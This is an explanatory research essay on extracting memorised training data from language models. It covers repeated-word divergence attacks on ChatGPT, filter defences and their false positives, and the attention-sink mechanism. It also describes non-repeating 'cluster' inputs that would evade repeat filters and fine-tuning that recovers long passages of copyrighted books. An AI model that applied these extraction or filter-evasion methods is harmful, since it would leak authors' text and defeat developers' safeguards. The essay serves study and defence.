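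A looser comparison would catch more near-copies but also block more innocent text. Even the ten-token rule blocked innocent text. More than 86 per cent of the reference summaries in a set of scientific papers and in a set of US bills contained at least one string from the filter, often just the title of an Act of Congress. In a Russian dataset the figure was 99.6 per cent, because GPT-Neo's vocabulary splits Russian words into many short tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a couple of words. The researchers report no observable loss of usefulness overall, but they inferred this from the reference answers and did not score the filtered model on the tasks.

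An output filter also needs the training data. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) lists this and the restriction to exact matches as limitations. OpenAI can search its own training data, but a business that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't search the data that model was trained on.

Sometimes the training data may contain nothing for a filter to match. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers trained a model, deleted every part of its training data that shared a run of a set number of tokens with certain passages, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed some of the passages word for word, and a filter built from the remaining data would have let them through. So even if a company removed a book from its training set, its model could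 still output sentences from that book.

### What filters cost and what they are good for

OpenAI's prompt filter also blocked prompts from people who were not attempting an attack. In *Repetitive prompt error 400*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user extracting information from web pages reports that the filter had begun to reject the pages. Another user puts the threshold at 200 repeats. In a second thread, *openAI API Error*, a contributor got the same error with transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, which produced long strings of repeated text when the sound was faint. In *Error Code 400 for Repetitive Prompt Patterns*, a developer complains that a simple prompt that had worked before started to fail at random.

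The error also appeared on Microsoft's Azure service. In *Server responded with a status 424 in Azure Open AI*, Yadav describes a document search that failed for the words "Medical insurance policy" but worked when he asked in a full sentence. The query contains no repetition, so the repetition was probably in a document that the search had added to the prompt. These few complaints don't show how often the filter went wrong, but they do show the problem with judging a prompt by its form, since a badly formatted web page can look like an attack.

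Filters are still useful. OpenAI closed the gap that Dropbox had found within five days, whereas retraining a large model takes far longer and might not have worked. After the first filter was added, attackers could no longer use the published prompt and had to find a new one, without knowing how long it would work. That discourages casual attackers and gives the developer time to work on the model itself.

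The case for the output filter is stronger. It cut exact copies from over 12,000 to four, took about a fifth of a millisecond per 50-token output, and would have worked as well against the repeated-word attack as against any other way of getting exact text. It is probably most valuable for ordinary users, who have no reason to disguise the output and may not realise that Copilot has given them someone else's code. *ParaPO* (2025), which proposes a training method instead, describes prompt engineering and output filtering as temporary safeguards that do not address the underlying causes. It is right about the causes, but "temporary" seems too harsh for an output filter, which a company can run for as long as it offers the service. However, the filter is part of the service and not the model, so its protection is lost if somebody steals the weights or the company publishes them.

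### Divergence in later models

Filters do not change a model's tendency to diverge, and Google's 2025 tests for *Gemini 2.5* still found divergence in more than half of attempts. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 70B, an older model that anyone can download and run without a filter, diverged on 78 per cent of 500 repetition prompts. The paper nevertheless calls such prompts an unreliable way to cause divergence. Neither result establishes how models released in 2026 behave.

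Filters make it harder for outsiders to find out how much text a model has memorised. If a company's filter blocks a test prompt, the researcher learns that the filter works but nothing about the model behind it. *OpenAI tried to thwart evidence collection in US suits, per unsealed claims* (Whitford, 2026) reports allegations by news organisations that OpenAI added blocks and filters to ChatGPT to stop them from gathering evidence of copyright infringement. These are claims by one side in a lawsuit, and a company accused of reproducing articles has a legitimate reason to block their reproduction, but the same filter can also keep outsiders from gathering evidence.

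## Why repeating a word makes a model diverge

When OpenAI began to block repeated words, nobody had explained why repetition made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot. Nasr and colleagues had offered only what they called speculation in their 2023 paper. Two years later, Itay Yona and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Oxford and Berkeley worked out much of the mechanism in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. A developer who knows what goes wrong inside the network can try to correct it there instead of guessing which prompts to refuse.

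### The marker between documents

Developers train a model on long sequences of documents joined end to end and separated by a special token. The text before this token usually doesn't help predict what comes after it. A recipe, for example, gives no clue to the court judgment that follows. So the model learns to ignore everything before the token. An attacker who could send this token to ChatGPT might make it drop the conversation and begin a new document, but OpenAI prevents users from inserting it.

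Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long run of one word has a similar effect. They looked for signs of this in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta that also diverges when it repeats a word. Its texts begin with a start-of-text token, which plays the same role as OpenAI's marker. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that every layer of the network updates. At each position in the run, the researchers measured how closely the direction of a vector from the last layer matched that of the start-of-text token. The match became much closer as the repetitions went on, but not in ordinary text sampled from the model. Since a model computes its predictions from its last-layer vectors, its predictions after many repetitions should resemble those it makes at the beginning of a text.

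This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the researchers could not inspect ChatGPT's internals, and LLaMA 7B did not emit training data when it diverged. They also could not explain why a run of "poem" would resemble the start of a text.

### What an attention sink does

The explanation lies in attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. At each step a model reads all the text so far, including its own output, so it makes no difference to this mechanism whether the user or the model wrote the repetitions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work separately. For every token, a head computes three vectors: a query, which describes what information would be useful at that position; a key, which describes what the token has to offer; and a value, which is the information itself. The head compares a token's query with the available keys, turns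 the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}=1$$

Here $v_j$ is the value of token $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. The sum stops at $i$ because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Otherwise the model could look up the token it was supposed to predict.

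In the phrase "the cat that the neighbours fed was", an attention head that links verbs to their subjects might give most of the attention from "was" to "cat". At most positions such a head has nothing useful to do, but its attention weights must still add up to one. Models learn to put the surplus on the first token, which becomes an attention sink whose value barely changes the head's output. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) found that almost 99 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.2 3B gave the first token more than 30 per cent of their attention on average, in passages of 64 tokens. Earlier research had found that models need this sink to write fluently.

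The start-of-text token can create a sink even when it is not at the start. When Kiya and colleagues moved it to the 16th position in Llama 2 7B, the share of heads with a sink there rose from almost zero to 76 per cent. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar test with an end-of-text token, which became the strongest sink in 88 to 95 per cent of trials on an ordinary model. These results connect the 2023 hypothesis to the 2025 explanation, because the marker between documents and a long run of one word both produce sinks.

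### How the network recognises the first token

Yona and colleagues traced the process in Llama 2 7B. In the first layer, a token's query matches its own key poorly, so the heads attend more to any other token than to the token itself. The first token has no other token to attend to, so all its attention goes to itself. Its output is therefore just its own value, while the output for every later token in ordinary text is a blend of values. The layer cannot identify position one directly, so in effect it detects a token that had nothing to mix with. The difference is clear enough for a single neuron to separate first tokens from all others without error.

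In the next layer, two neurons respond to this mark by adding very large numbers to the token's vector. A neuron here is a small unit that reacts to one pattern in a vector and adds another pattern to it. To check that these two were responsible, the researchers switched them off, and the first token's vector became much smaller.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain how a large vector comes to attract attention. Before each attention layer, the network rescales every vector to a standard size. If a few of a vector's numbers are enormous, the rescaling shrinks the rest to almost nothing. All the enlarged vectors therefore end up nearly identical, whatever word they started from, and the heads can learn to send their surplus attention to this one fixed target. The word itself hardly affects whether the first vector is enlarged. When Sun and colleagues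 put each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, 31,887 of them received an enlarged vector.

Kiya and colleagues tested this most directly by forcing the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. The proportion of heads that used that token as a sink rose from under 1 per cent to 84 per cent in Llama 2 7B, and from 0.1 to 74 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B. The effect was much weaker in Mistral 7B, where the proportion rose from 4 to 15 per cent. In all five models they tested, applying the change to only the first three layers produced at least 90 per cent of the full effect, which supports the view that very early layers determine which token the network treats as first.

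*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently describes a similar two-layer circuit in newer Llama models. It also reports an exception in Mistral 7B, which lost its first-position sink almost completely without its start-of-text token, so its sink seems to depend more on the token itself than on the token's position.

### Why a long run looks like a first token

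If a text consists only of the word "poem", every token has the same value vector. An attention head averages these vectors, so its output is that same vector whatever the attention weights. The thousandth "poem" therefore gets the same output as the first, even though it attends to a thousand tokens.

In a real attack, some other text comes before the run, such as the start-of-text token and the user's instruction. These tokens enter the average too, but their influence shrinks as the run grows. Yona and colleagues express this as a theorem. Let $S_n$ be a text with $k$ fixed tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token $x$, let $S^*$ be a text that contains only $x$, and let $T$ be the network. Then

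$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\left\lVert T(S_n)_{n+k}-T(S^*)_1\right\rVert=0$$

With enough repetitions, the vector for the last copy of $x$ gets arbitrarily close to the vector $x$ would have alone at the start of a text.

The proof for one layer is short. The scores in a head can differ only by a limited amount, so no single token can take more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of the attention, where $\delta$ depends on that limit. The $k$ fixed tokens together take at most $ke^{\delta}/n$, and everything else goes to copies of $x$, which all contribute the same value. The fixed tokens can therefore move the average away from $x$'s own value by no more than

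$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector. Only $n$ changes, so doubling the number of repetitions halves this bound. Suppose a head divides its attention equally and the instruction is ten tokens long. The instruction gets half the attention after ten repetitions, a tenth after 90 and a hundredth after 990.

In the later layers, the last copy of the repeated word attends to earlier copies, some of whose vectors have not converged, and the published proof does not deal with these explicitly. The conclusion should still hold, because the unconverged copies make up a smaller share of the run as it gets longer. In any case, the explanation depends mostly on the first layer, where the mistake begins.

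A theorem about infinitely many repetitions does not establish how many a real model needs. The researchers repeated each of four short words up to 500 times in Llama 2, after a short prefix, and the first layer's output already approached its output for the word alone. They also recorded how many repetitions it took to create a false sink in four models.

| Model | Repetitions needed | Neurons that enlarge the vector |
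|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |

Switching off these neurons shrank the vectors of both the repeated tokens and the real first token. This is good evidence that repetition activates the same neurons that normally create the sink.

The numbers in the table roughly indicate how easily each model forms false sinks, but not how easily it leaks text. They also depend on the token. The researchers tested the tokens in the phrase "Another one bites the dust", and in Llama 2 three of them ("Another", "bit" and "dust") did not create sinks however often they occurred. The theorem applies to those tokens too, so something else about a token must affect whether the neurons respond. The account of the first layer applies only to Llama 2. All four models have the enlarging neurons, but the researchers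 say the first layers of the others behave differently.

The explanation fits the 2023 finding that words of two or more tokens rarely cause divergence. In a run of a two-token word, the values alternate, so their average never matches the value of a single token. Similarly, when Kiya and colleagues placed one different token near the start of a run, the vectors before it were enlarged and those after it were mostly normal. If this explanation is right, the two-token strings that Dropbox found should have been harmless, unless the two tokens were similar enough for the network to treat them alike.

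### What goes wrong after that

It is less clear how false sinks disrupt the output. Yona and colleagues report that repeated tokens get as much attention as the first token gets in an ordinary sentence. That cannot be true of each token's share of attention, because the shares add up to one and a thousand tokens cannot each have half. The repeated tokens may all get the same high score before the attention head converts scores into shares.

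Two later studies found that attention spreads out in such runs. Kiya and colleagues gave five models runs of 64 identical tokens with nothing before them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors were enlarged at every position, but no head in any of the five models gave the first token more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, likewise found that Llama 2 and BLOOM, another open model, lost their usual sink when the text was a single repeated word. So repetition could harm the model by creating false sinks that draw attention away from the instruction, or by leaving the model without one clear place to put its surplus attention. Both would follow from the same mistake in the first layers, and nobody seems to have separated their effects.

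There is some evidence that extra sinks make predictions worse. Peng and colleagues put up to eight start-of-text tokens in a row before ordinary web text and measured how well models predicted the text. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average loss rose from 3.22 with one such token to 3.92 with eight, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token roughly halved. Eight repetitions are far fewer than the hundreds in the ChatGPT attack, but the result shows that a model can be quite sensitive to repeated start-of-text tokens.

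### Inputs that do not repeat

Yona and colleagues then used their explanation to look for other inputs that the first layer would mishandle. They found that, for many tokens in Llama 2, a single head detects whether the token comes first or later. Different heads do this for different tokens, so the vocabulary falls into clusters by head. One cluster is mostly word fragments, while another includes ordinary words such as "house" and "September".

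Each of these heads attends to tokens unlike the one it is processing. If the text contains only tokens from its own cluster, the head has no such token to attend to and processes them much as it would a token on its own. The researchers call the use of such text a cluster attack. They give two examples, each made of two different tokens from the same cluster. After the enlarging layer, the vectors had lengths of 18.4 and 16.5 for one pair and 19.0 and 14.3 for the other. Ordinary tokens, apart from the start-of-text token, had much shorter vectors at that point.

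A filter that counts repeats would miss such inputs because no token has to occur twice. OpenAI's wider filter, which also catches repeated strings of several tokens, would probably miss them too, since an attacker could keep choosing new tokens from a cluster. Blocking the clusters would be difficult because it would mean refusing text that contained too many common words of a certain kind.

However, the cluster method has not been shown to work as an attack on a real product. The researchers found the clusters by examining Llama 2's weights, which an outsider cannot do with ChatGPT. They did not test the inputs against OpenAI's filter or measure how often the inputs made a model leak training data. The examples show that two different words can trigger the circuit, but this is an early step in a process whose last step is still unexplained.

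### Repairing the neuron

The repair in the 2025 paper prevents false sinks by controlling one of Llama 2's enlarging neurons. While the model processes the prompt, the repair records the neuron's activity at the second token, where there should be no sink. It then sets the neuron to this value at every later token, both in the prompt and in the model's answer. The first token keeps its own value, so the real sink remains.

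To check for side effects, the researchers ran three models on five standard benchmarks before and after the change. The results, as percentages, changed as follows:

| Benchmark | LLaMA 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

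The researchers call these differences negligible. That seems fair for the two Llama models, whose results moved in both directions. Mistral scored slightly lower on every benchmark, which may reflect a small but real loss of ability. There are no results for Llama 3. The benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, so they would not show whether the repair causes problems with long tables or computer logs, where repetition is normal.

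The evidence that the repair works is weaker than the evidence that it has little downside. The paper gives two examples in which LLaMA 7B diverges without the repair but not with it. It does not report how often repaired models still diverge over many attempts, or how much memorised text models emit before and after the repair.

Even so, this fix is better than a prompt filter. It does not reject a user's badly formatted web page, and it should work against cluster inputs as well as repeated words, because both depend on the same neurons. However, it leaves the memorised text in place, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the fix, because it is an addition to the model's code.

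The researchers say that the repair does not fully address the weakness. Holding a neuron steady changes how the network reacts to a long run of one token. But by the theorem, the first layer still cannot distinguish a sufficiently long run from a single token, so other parts of the network may respond to such a run in ways that nobody has found.

### From divergence to training data

The largest gap in the explanation is why divergence leads to leakage. A model that behaves as though a new text were starting could write almost anything, and Yona and colleagues say they do not know how attention sinks lead a model to emit training data.

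The researchers' own example of a leak is weak. Meta has not published the training data of the Llama models, so the researchers used Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. After 50 repetitions of the word "as", the model wrote a short explanation of 3D printing, which they matched to a web page in its training data. But the output only paraphrases the page, so it does not count as memorised under the 50-token test. It describes how software slices a digital model into layers, as almost any introduction to the subject would.

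Ko and colleagues addressed the same gap by measuring how certain a model was of each next token. They sorted responses to repetition prompts into those that contained verbatim training text, those that diverged into meaningless text, and those that did not diverge. Leaks tended to occur with a sustained rise in entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens instead of favouring a few. The researchers used this signal to design inputs more likely to produce memorised text. They do not claim that high entropy is enough to cause a leak, so the signal helps predict leaks but does not explain them.

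It is also uncertain whether the 2025 explanation applies to the ChatGPT attack. The theorem assumes that a token's position affects only its queries and keys. This is true of the Llama models, which use rotary position embedding (RoPE) to rotate those vectors by an amount that depends on position. Older GPT models instead add position information to the token's vector before the first layer, so two copies of "poem" do not have identical values. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-2 a single repeated word, it kept its usual sink on the first token. OpenAI has not published the design of the model that ran ChatGPT in 2023. If that model encoded position as GPT-2 does, repetition must have made it diverge through a different mechanism or a more complicated version of this one.

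### Models designed without attention sinks

Some recent models have weaker sinks, or none on ordinary tokens, because their designers changed how attention works. They did so mainly to handle long texts better and to make the models easier to compress. If sinks cause divergence, these models might be less likely to diverge when a word is repeated, even without a repair.

One method is gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a number that depends on the current token. A head with nothing useful to contribute can then reduce its output almost to zero, so it has less need for a place to put surplus attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and the largest number in the model's vectors from about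 1,053 to about 94. But according to the same paper, this evidence comes from a model with 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and companies now deploy larger models that handle longer texts.

Other researchers agree that gating has a large effect on sinks but disagree about whether it removes them. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that gates for each head removed sinks while barely reducing the models' ability to predict text. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that gating makes sinks about three to five times weaker but mostly leaves them in the same place. An end-of-text token in the middle of a passage was still the strongest sink in 71 to 99 per cent of trials on the gated model. A gated model might therefore still be sensitive, though less so, to anything that resembles the marker between documents.

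Removing the enlarged vectors is not enough to remove sinks either. When Sun and colleagues changed how their models rescale vectors, the largest values fell from 3,818 to 92, but the proportion of heads with a sink fell only from 46 to 42 per cent. These models singled out the first token in another way. A model like this might have no enlarging neuron for a repair to control, even though it still has a sink. Sinks may also occur in networks that don't use ordinary attention, since *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in one of them, Mamba.

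OpenAI took another approach in its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each attention head has a learned number that competes with the real tokens for attention but adds nothing to the output, so it acts as a virtual sink. Fu and colleagues found that gpt-oss kept its normal attention pattern when they gave it a run of one repeated word. This may be because the output is larger for a run than for a single token, which gives the network a way to distinguish them. For example, if the sink has the same score as each real token, a single token gets half the attention, while nine identical tokens together get nine tenths. The convergence theorem assumes that all the attention goes to real tokens, so it does not cover this design.

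The argument also covers a gated model, at least if the gate depends smoothly on the current token. The gate acts on the average after the attention head has computed it, and in a long run of one word that average still approaches the value of the word alone. Gating may keep the network from responding too strongly to this, but it doesn't help the network distinguish the long run from the single word.

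These predictions about behaviour are based on measurements of attention and could easily be wrong. Fu and colleagues did not report whether gpt-oss kept repeating the word, or what it wrote if it stopped. There seems to be no published test of whether models without ordinary sinks diverge less often or leak less text. Such a test would not be difficult, since gpt-oss is free to download. Because its training data is secret, researchers would have to compare its output with a large collection of web text, as Nasr and colleagues did for ChatGPT.

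## Fine-tuning that brings back suppressed text

A filter or a repaired neuron protects a model only while the model stays as its developer left it. Companies such as OpenAI and Google have let paying customers fine-tune their models, for example to write in a house style or handle an unusual kind of document. The customer uploads example prompts with the answers the model should give, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer never sees the weights, but the training changes them and can undo part of the chat training that keeps memorised text out of the model's answers.

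### The earlier attack on ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues showed this on ChatGPT in late 2023 and early 2024. They fine-tuned the chat model to continue text as a base model does, then prompted it with random five-token fragments of Wikipedia. The fine-tuned model produced training text in more than 23 per cent of attempts, and did so over 900 times as often as the original. The word-repetition attack had raised the rate about 150-fold.

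Fine-tuning also let the attacker choose which text to extract. The researchers could not control which text the repeated-word attack produced, but the fine-tuned model could reconstruct a particular news article or book.

The researchers expected this attack to be harder to patch than the repeated-word attack unless OpenAI significantly changed its fine-tuning service. A five-token prompt looks ordinary, so a prompt filter has little to detect. But OpenAI could still have rejected the training examples, since few honest customers need a chatbot that only continues fragments of text.

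### From plot summaries to published text

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) chose a task that would be much harder for a model to refuse. They fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into prose, as commercial writing assistants do, and measured how much of the prose came word for word from published books.

The researchers bought the books and cut each one into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each excerpt in about half its length. During fine-tuning, a model received a summary, the author's name and a word count, and learned to produce the original excerpt. The test used summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

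The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and tested them on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, by 15 authors, the fine-tuning data consisted of the same author's other books. For the other 51, by 32 authors, it consisted only of books by Haruki Murakami.

The prompts contained no passages from the test books, but the summaries in them kept the characters' names, followed the original order of the sentences, and often repeated short phrases. The researchers therefore discounted matching phrases that were already in the prompt.

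Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five consecutive words. They sampled 100 outputs for each excerpt and combined the matches. If one output reproduces words 1 to 60 of a 100-word page and another reproduces words 41 to 90, coverage is 90 per cent, although neither output contains more than 60 words of the page. The average book had about 300 excerpts, so its coverage combines matches from about 30,000 outputs, and nobody could get a whole novel this way with a single request.

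### Typical books and record books

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 7.4 per cent of a book on average, and its longest matching passage in any of the 81 books was 26 words. The researchers did not run the full test on the other two models before fine-tuning because of the cost, but report that preliminary experiments showed the same behaviour.

Average coverage across the three models was 35 per cent for books tested after fine-tuning on the same author's work and 49 per cent for those tested after fine-tuning on Murakami's. The paper's abstract reports that the three models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book, but only three of the 153 results in the Murakami group exceed 80 per cent: *Coraline* and *Twilight* with GPT-4o, and *Sapiens* with Gemini. DeepSeek's best result was 74 per cent, also for *Sapiens*.

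The results for GPT-4o after training on Murakami show how much books differ:

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest passage before, in words | Longest passage after, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 | 394 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 15 | 467 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 18 | 425 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 15 | 20 |
| *Beach Read* | 7.2% | 38.0% | 13 | 17 |
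| *Gone Girl* | 6.2% | 35.0% | 17 | 95 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 | 15 |

Coverage alone can mislead. The model's output matched almost half of *The Client*, a thriller by John Grisham, but never more than 20 words in a row. Some of those fragments may come from memorised passages that the model reproduced with small changes. Others are probably phrases that any novelist might use, and a model that has just learned to write like a novelist will produce many of them in 30,000 attempts.

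Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage arises by chance by comparing the fine-tuned models' outputs with books unrelated to the prompts. The average coverage was 11.1 per cent. GPT-4o's coverage before fine-tuning was lower, at 7.4 per cent, so it is not evidence of memorisation. Chance coverage after fine-tuning is probably higher than 11.1 per cent, because a model describing the right scene with the right characters is more likely to match the book by accident.

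Long passages are much better evidence of memorisation than short ones. In the Murakami group, 77 per cent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 or more. Runs of 50 or more made up a little under 3 per cent of the average book, and runs of 20 or more made up nearly 6 per cent. The threshold that Nasr and colleagues applied to ChatGPT was 50 tokens, or about 38 words. By that standard, the models reproduced between 3 and 6 per cent of an average book in this group, and only about 1 per cent in the same-author group.

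Even so, the models reproduced at least one long passage from most books. The median length of GPT-4o's longest passage was 102 words in the Murakami group and 63 in the same-author group. For a few books, the models reproduced long passages throughout, with runs of 50 words or more making up 69 per cent of *Coraline* and 44 per cent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

Fine-tuning on Murakami's books probably didn't release more text than fine-tuning on an author's own books would have. The Murakami group contains different books, including many more bestsellers. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's coverage and its number of ratings on the book site Goodreads. This fits the earlier finding that models are most likely to memorise text that exists in many copies.

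### Where the passages came from

A 467-word passage is far too long to match by chance. It could in principle have come from the fine-tuning data, the prompt or the model's original weights.

The Murakami experiments rule out the fine-tuning data as the source of the recovered text, because his books do not contain *The Hunger Games*. This is slightly less certain for the same-author tests, since authors reuse phrases and sometimes whole essays. DeepSeek provides further evidence because the researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones alongside them. The extra weights were never trained on the test books, so the text must have been in the original weights.

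The prompt is a more plausible source, because a summary half as long as the excerpt contains a lot of information. If the prompt supplied the text, summaries closer to the original wording should have produced longer matches. Liu and colleagues compared four measures of this closeness with the longest match for each of 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model. Every correlation was weak, between −0.09 and 0.09.

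The models also often reproduced a different part of the book from the one summarised in the prompt. This was true of 40 per cent of GPT-4o's matching passages of more than 20 words, 21 per cent of Gemini's and 14 per cent of DeepSeek's. In one case, DeepSeek received a summary of a scene in *The Remains of the Day* in which two butlers discuss the nature of dignity. It paraphrased the scene, then reproduced word for word a passage on the same theme from several pages later. The summary could not have supplied those words, but it seems to have worked as a cue, since passages reproduced this way were 4.4 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be among the tenth of the book most similar to the prompt.

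The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published both the base model and the chat version. Liu and colleagues measured the same books at each stage. The base model's output covered as much as 92 per cent of a book, with matching stretches of up to 2,680 words. Coverage fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent in the chat version, then rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent after fine-tuning on Murakami's writing. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although the fine-tuning data was all in English.

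This shows that the model had memorised the text before chat training and retained much of it afterwards. It is unclear how much the chat training erased, because the text that this particular fine-tuning did not recover may have been lost or may still be in the model.

These results make it very unlikely that the model composes the long passages from scratch. They also conflict with developers' statements to regulators, such as OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". A model that can produce hundreds of words of a novel from a description of the plot must store that wording in some form, though whether its weights legally count as a copy is a separate question.

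How the books got into the training data is less certain. Liu and colleagues searched for the 50 longest passages from each book in two collections of web text totalling over eight trillion tokens. On average, 61 per cent of a book's passages had no exact match, which the researchers take as a sign that the models trained on complete books. But the figure falls to 26 per cent if the search ignores capitals and punctuation. Even then, the search missed one passage from *Divergent* because stray formatting had broken it up on a web page in the collection. The researchers also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections. Complete copies were therefore available, but this doesn't show who used them. The source matters to a developer trying to remove the books, because deleting the pirated copies from a training set would leave the text copied on ordinary websites.

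The three models tended to reproduce the same books and even the same words, with correlations of at least 0.90 between their coverage scores. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to shared training data. That is likely for the long passages, but the short matches that make up most of the coverage could also overlap because some books contain more common phrases than others.

### Why training on one author releases another

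The amount of text that fine-tuning releases depends mostly on the book in the test and very little on the author in the fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning releases text already in the weights by teaching the model a particular author's style. They replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors in five pairs of training and test authors. Coverage hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of results. The longest passages varied more, by 15 to 21 per cent, which is not surprising because that measure depends on a single lucky output.

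The amount of data does not seem to matter much either. The team had only 329 training examples for *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*, compared with more than 5,000 for Murakami, but DeepSeek still produced a 116-word passage.

The researchers then tried two kinds of fine-tuning data without copyright problems. One was a set of public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf. The other was 5,736 machine-written stories credited to an invented author, the same number of examples as in the Murakami data. Training on Woolf released about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as training on Murakami had. The synthetic stories raised coverage only slightly and produced virtually no long passages. Liu and colleagues describe the amount as near zero in their ICML 2026 abstract, which fits the long passages better than the coverage.

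Fine-tuning on the synthetic stories used the same format and number of examples, yet the model still did not reproduce most of the book. This helps rule out the idea that any fine-tuning on this task would release the text. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether the model saw the fine-tuning text during its original training. Training on a familiar novel would then strengthen the link between descriptions and stored wording, for other novels as well. They cite Kotha and Liang (2026), who found that repeating some of the original training data during fine-tuning brings back knowledge that the model acquired from it, even when the task is unrelated.

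This is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment does not establish it. Besides being more familiar, Woolf's novels are literary prose by a real author, whereas the synthetic stories came from a dataset of deliberately simple texts. A model trained to write simple machine prose will be less likely to write like Margaret Atwood, and so less likely to reproduce her sentences, whether or not it has seen the stories before. The invented name may also matter, because training on Woolf teaches the model to respond to an author's name with that author's actual words, and an author who does not exist has none to recall.

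Novels published after the models' original training ended would make a better control, because they are literary prose by real authors that the models could not have memorised. If fine-tuning on such novels released as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Woolf did, familiarity would not be the cause. The test would also need to try extracting more than one book, because the researchers ran both the Woolf and the synthetic experiments only on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which is among the easiest books in the study to extract.

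Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the chat training. Ko and colleagues designed a method on this principle, in which they fine-tune a chat model on questions paired with wrong answers, without the usual conversation template, and then try to extract text from it. This data teaches the model nothing useful about quoting books. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT likewise trained the model to continue text rather than quote it. Fine-tuning may both weaken the chat training and teach the model to connect summaries with exact wording. The kind of fine-tuning seems to matter, because training on synthetic stories also moved the model away from its usual chat behaviour but released little suppressed text.

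The conclusion that the text was in the weights holds despite this uncertainty. But the uncertainty matters for defence, because a developer who believed that only familiar text was dangerous to fine-tune on might let customers fine-tune on anything new.

### Training a model to forget

Chat training was never designed to delete books, but unlearning methods do try to delete chosen material from a finished model. They are attractive because retraining a large model without the material would cost about as much as training it the first time.

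One standard method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. During training, the developer measures how badly the model predicts a passage with a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ for the tokens of the passage. The loss is low when the model gives every correct token a high probability. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Unlearning moves them along it:

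$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. The loss has no upper limit, and too many steps would ruin the model, so developers often combine this with normal training on text they want the model to keep.

Unlearning can raise the loss on a passage without removing the passage from the model. In the earlier example, a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.95 and completes the passage about once in 13 attempts. If unlearning reduced the probability of the first token to one in a million and left the rest alone, the loss would rise from about 2.6 to 16, and the model would produce the passage about once in 12 million attempts. The unlearning would look successful by either measure, but the other 49 tokens would be as well memorised as before, and a small change that restored the first would bring back the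 whole passage. Real unlearning changes many probabilities at once, but its objective does not particularly favour erasing the text thoroughly.

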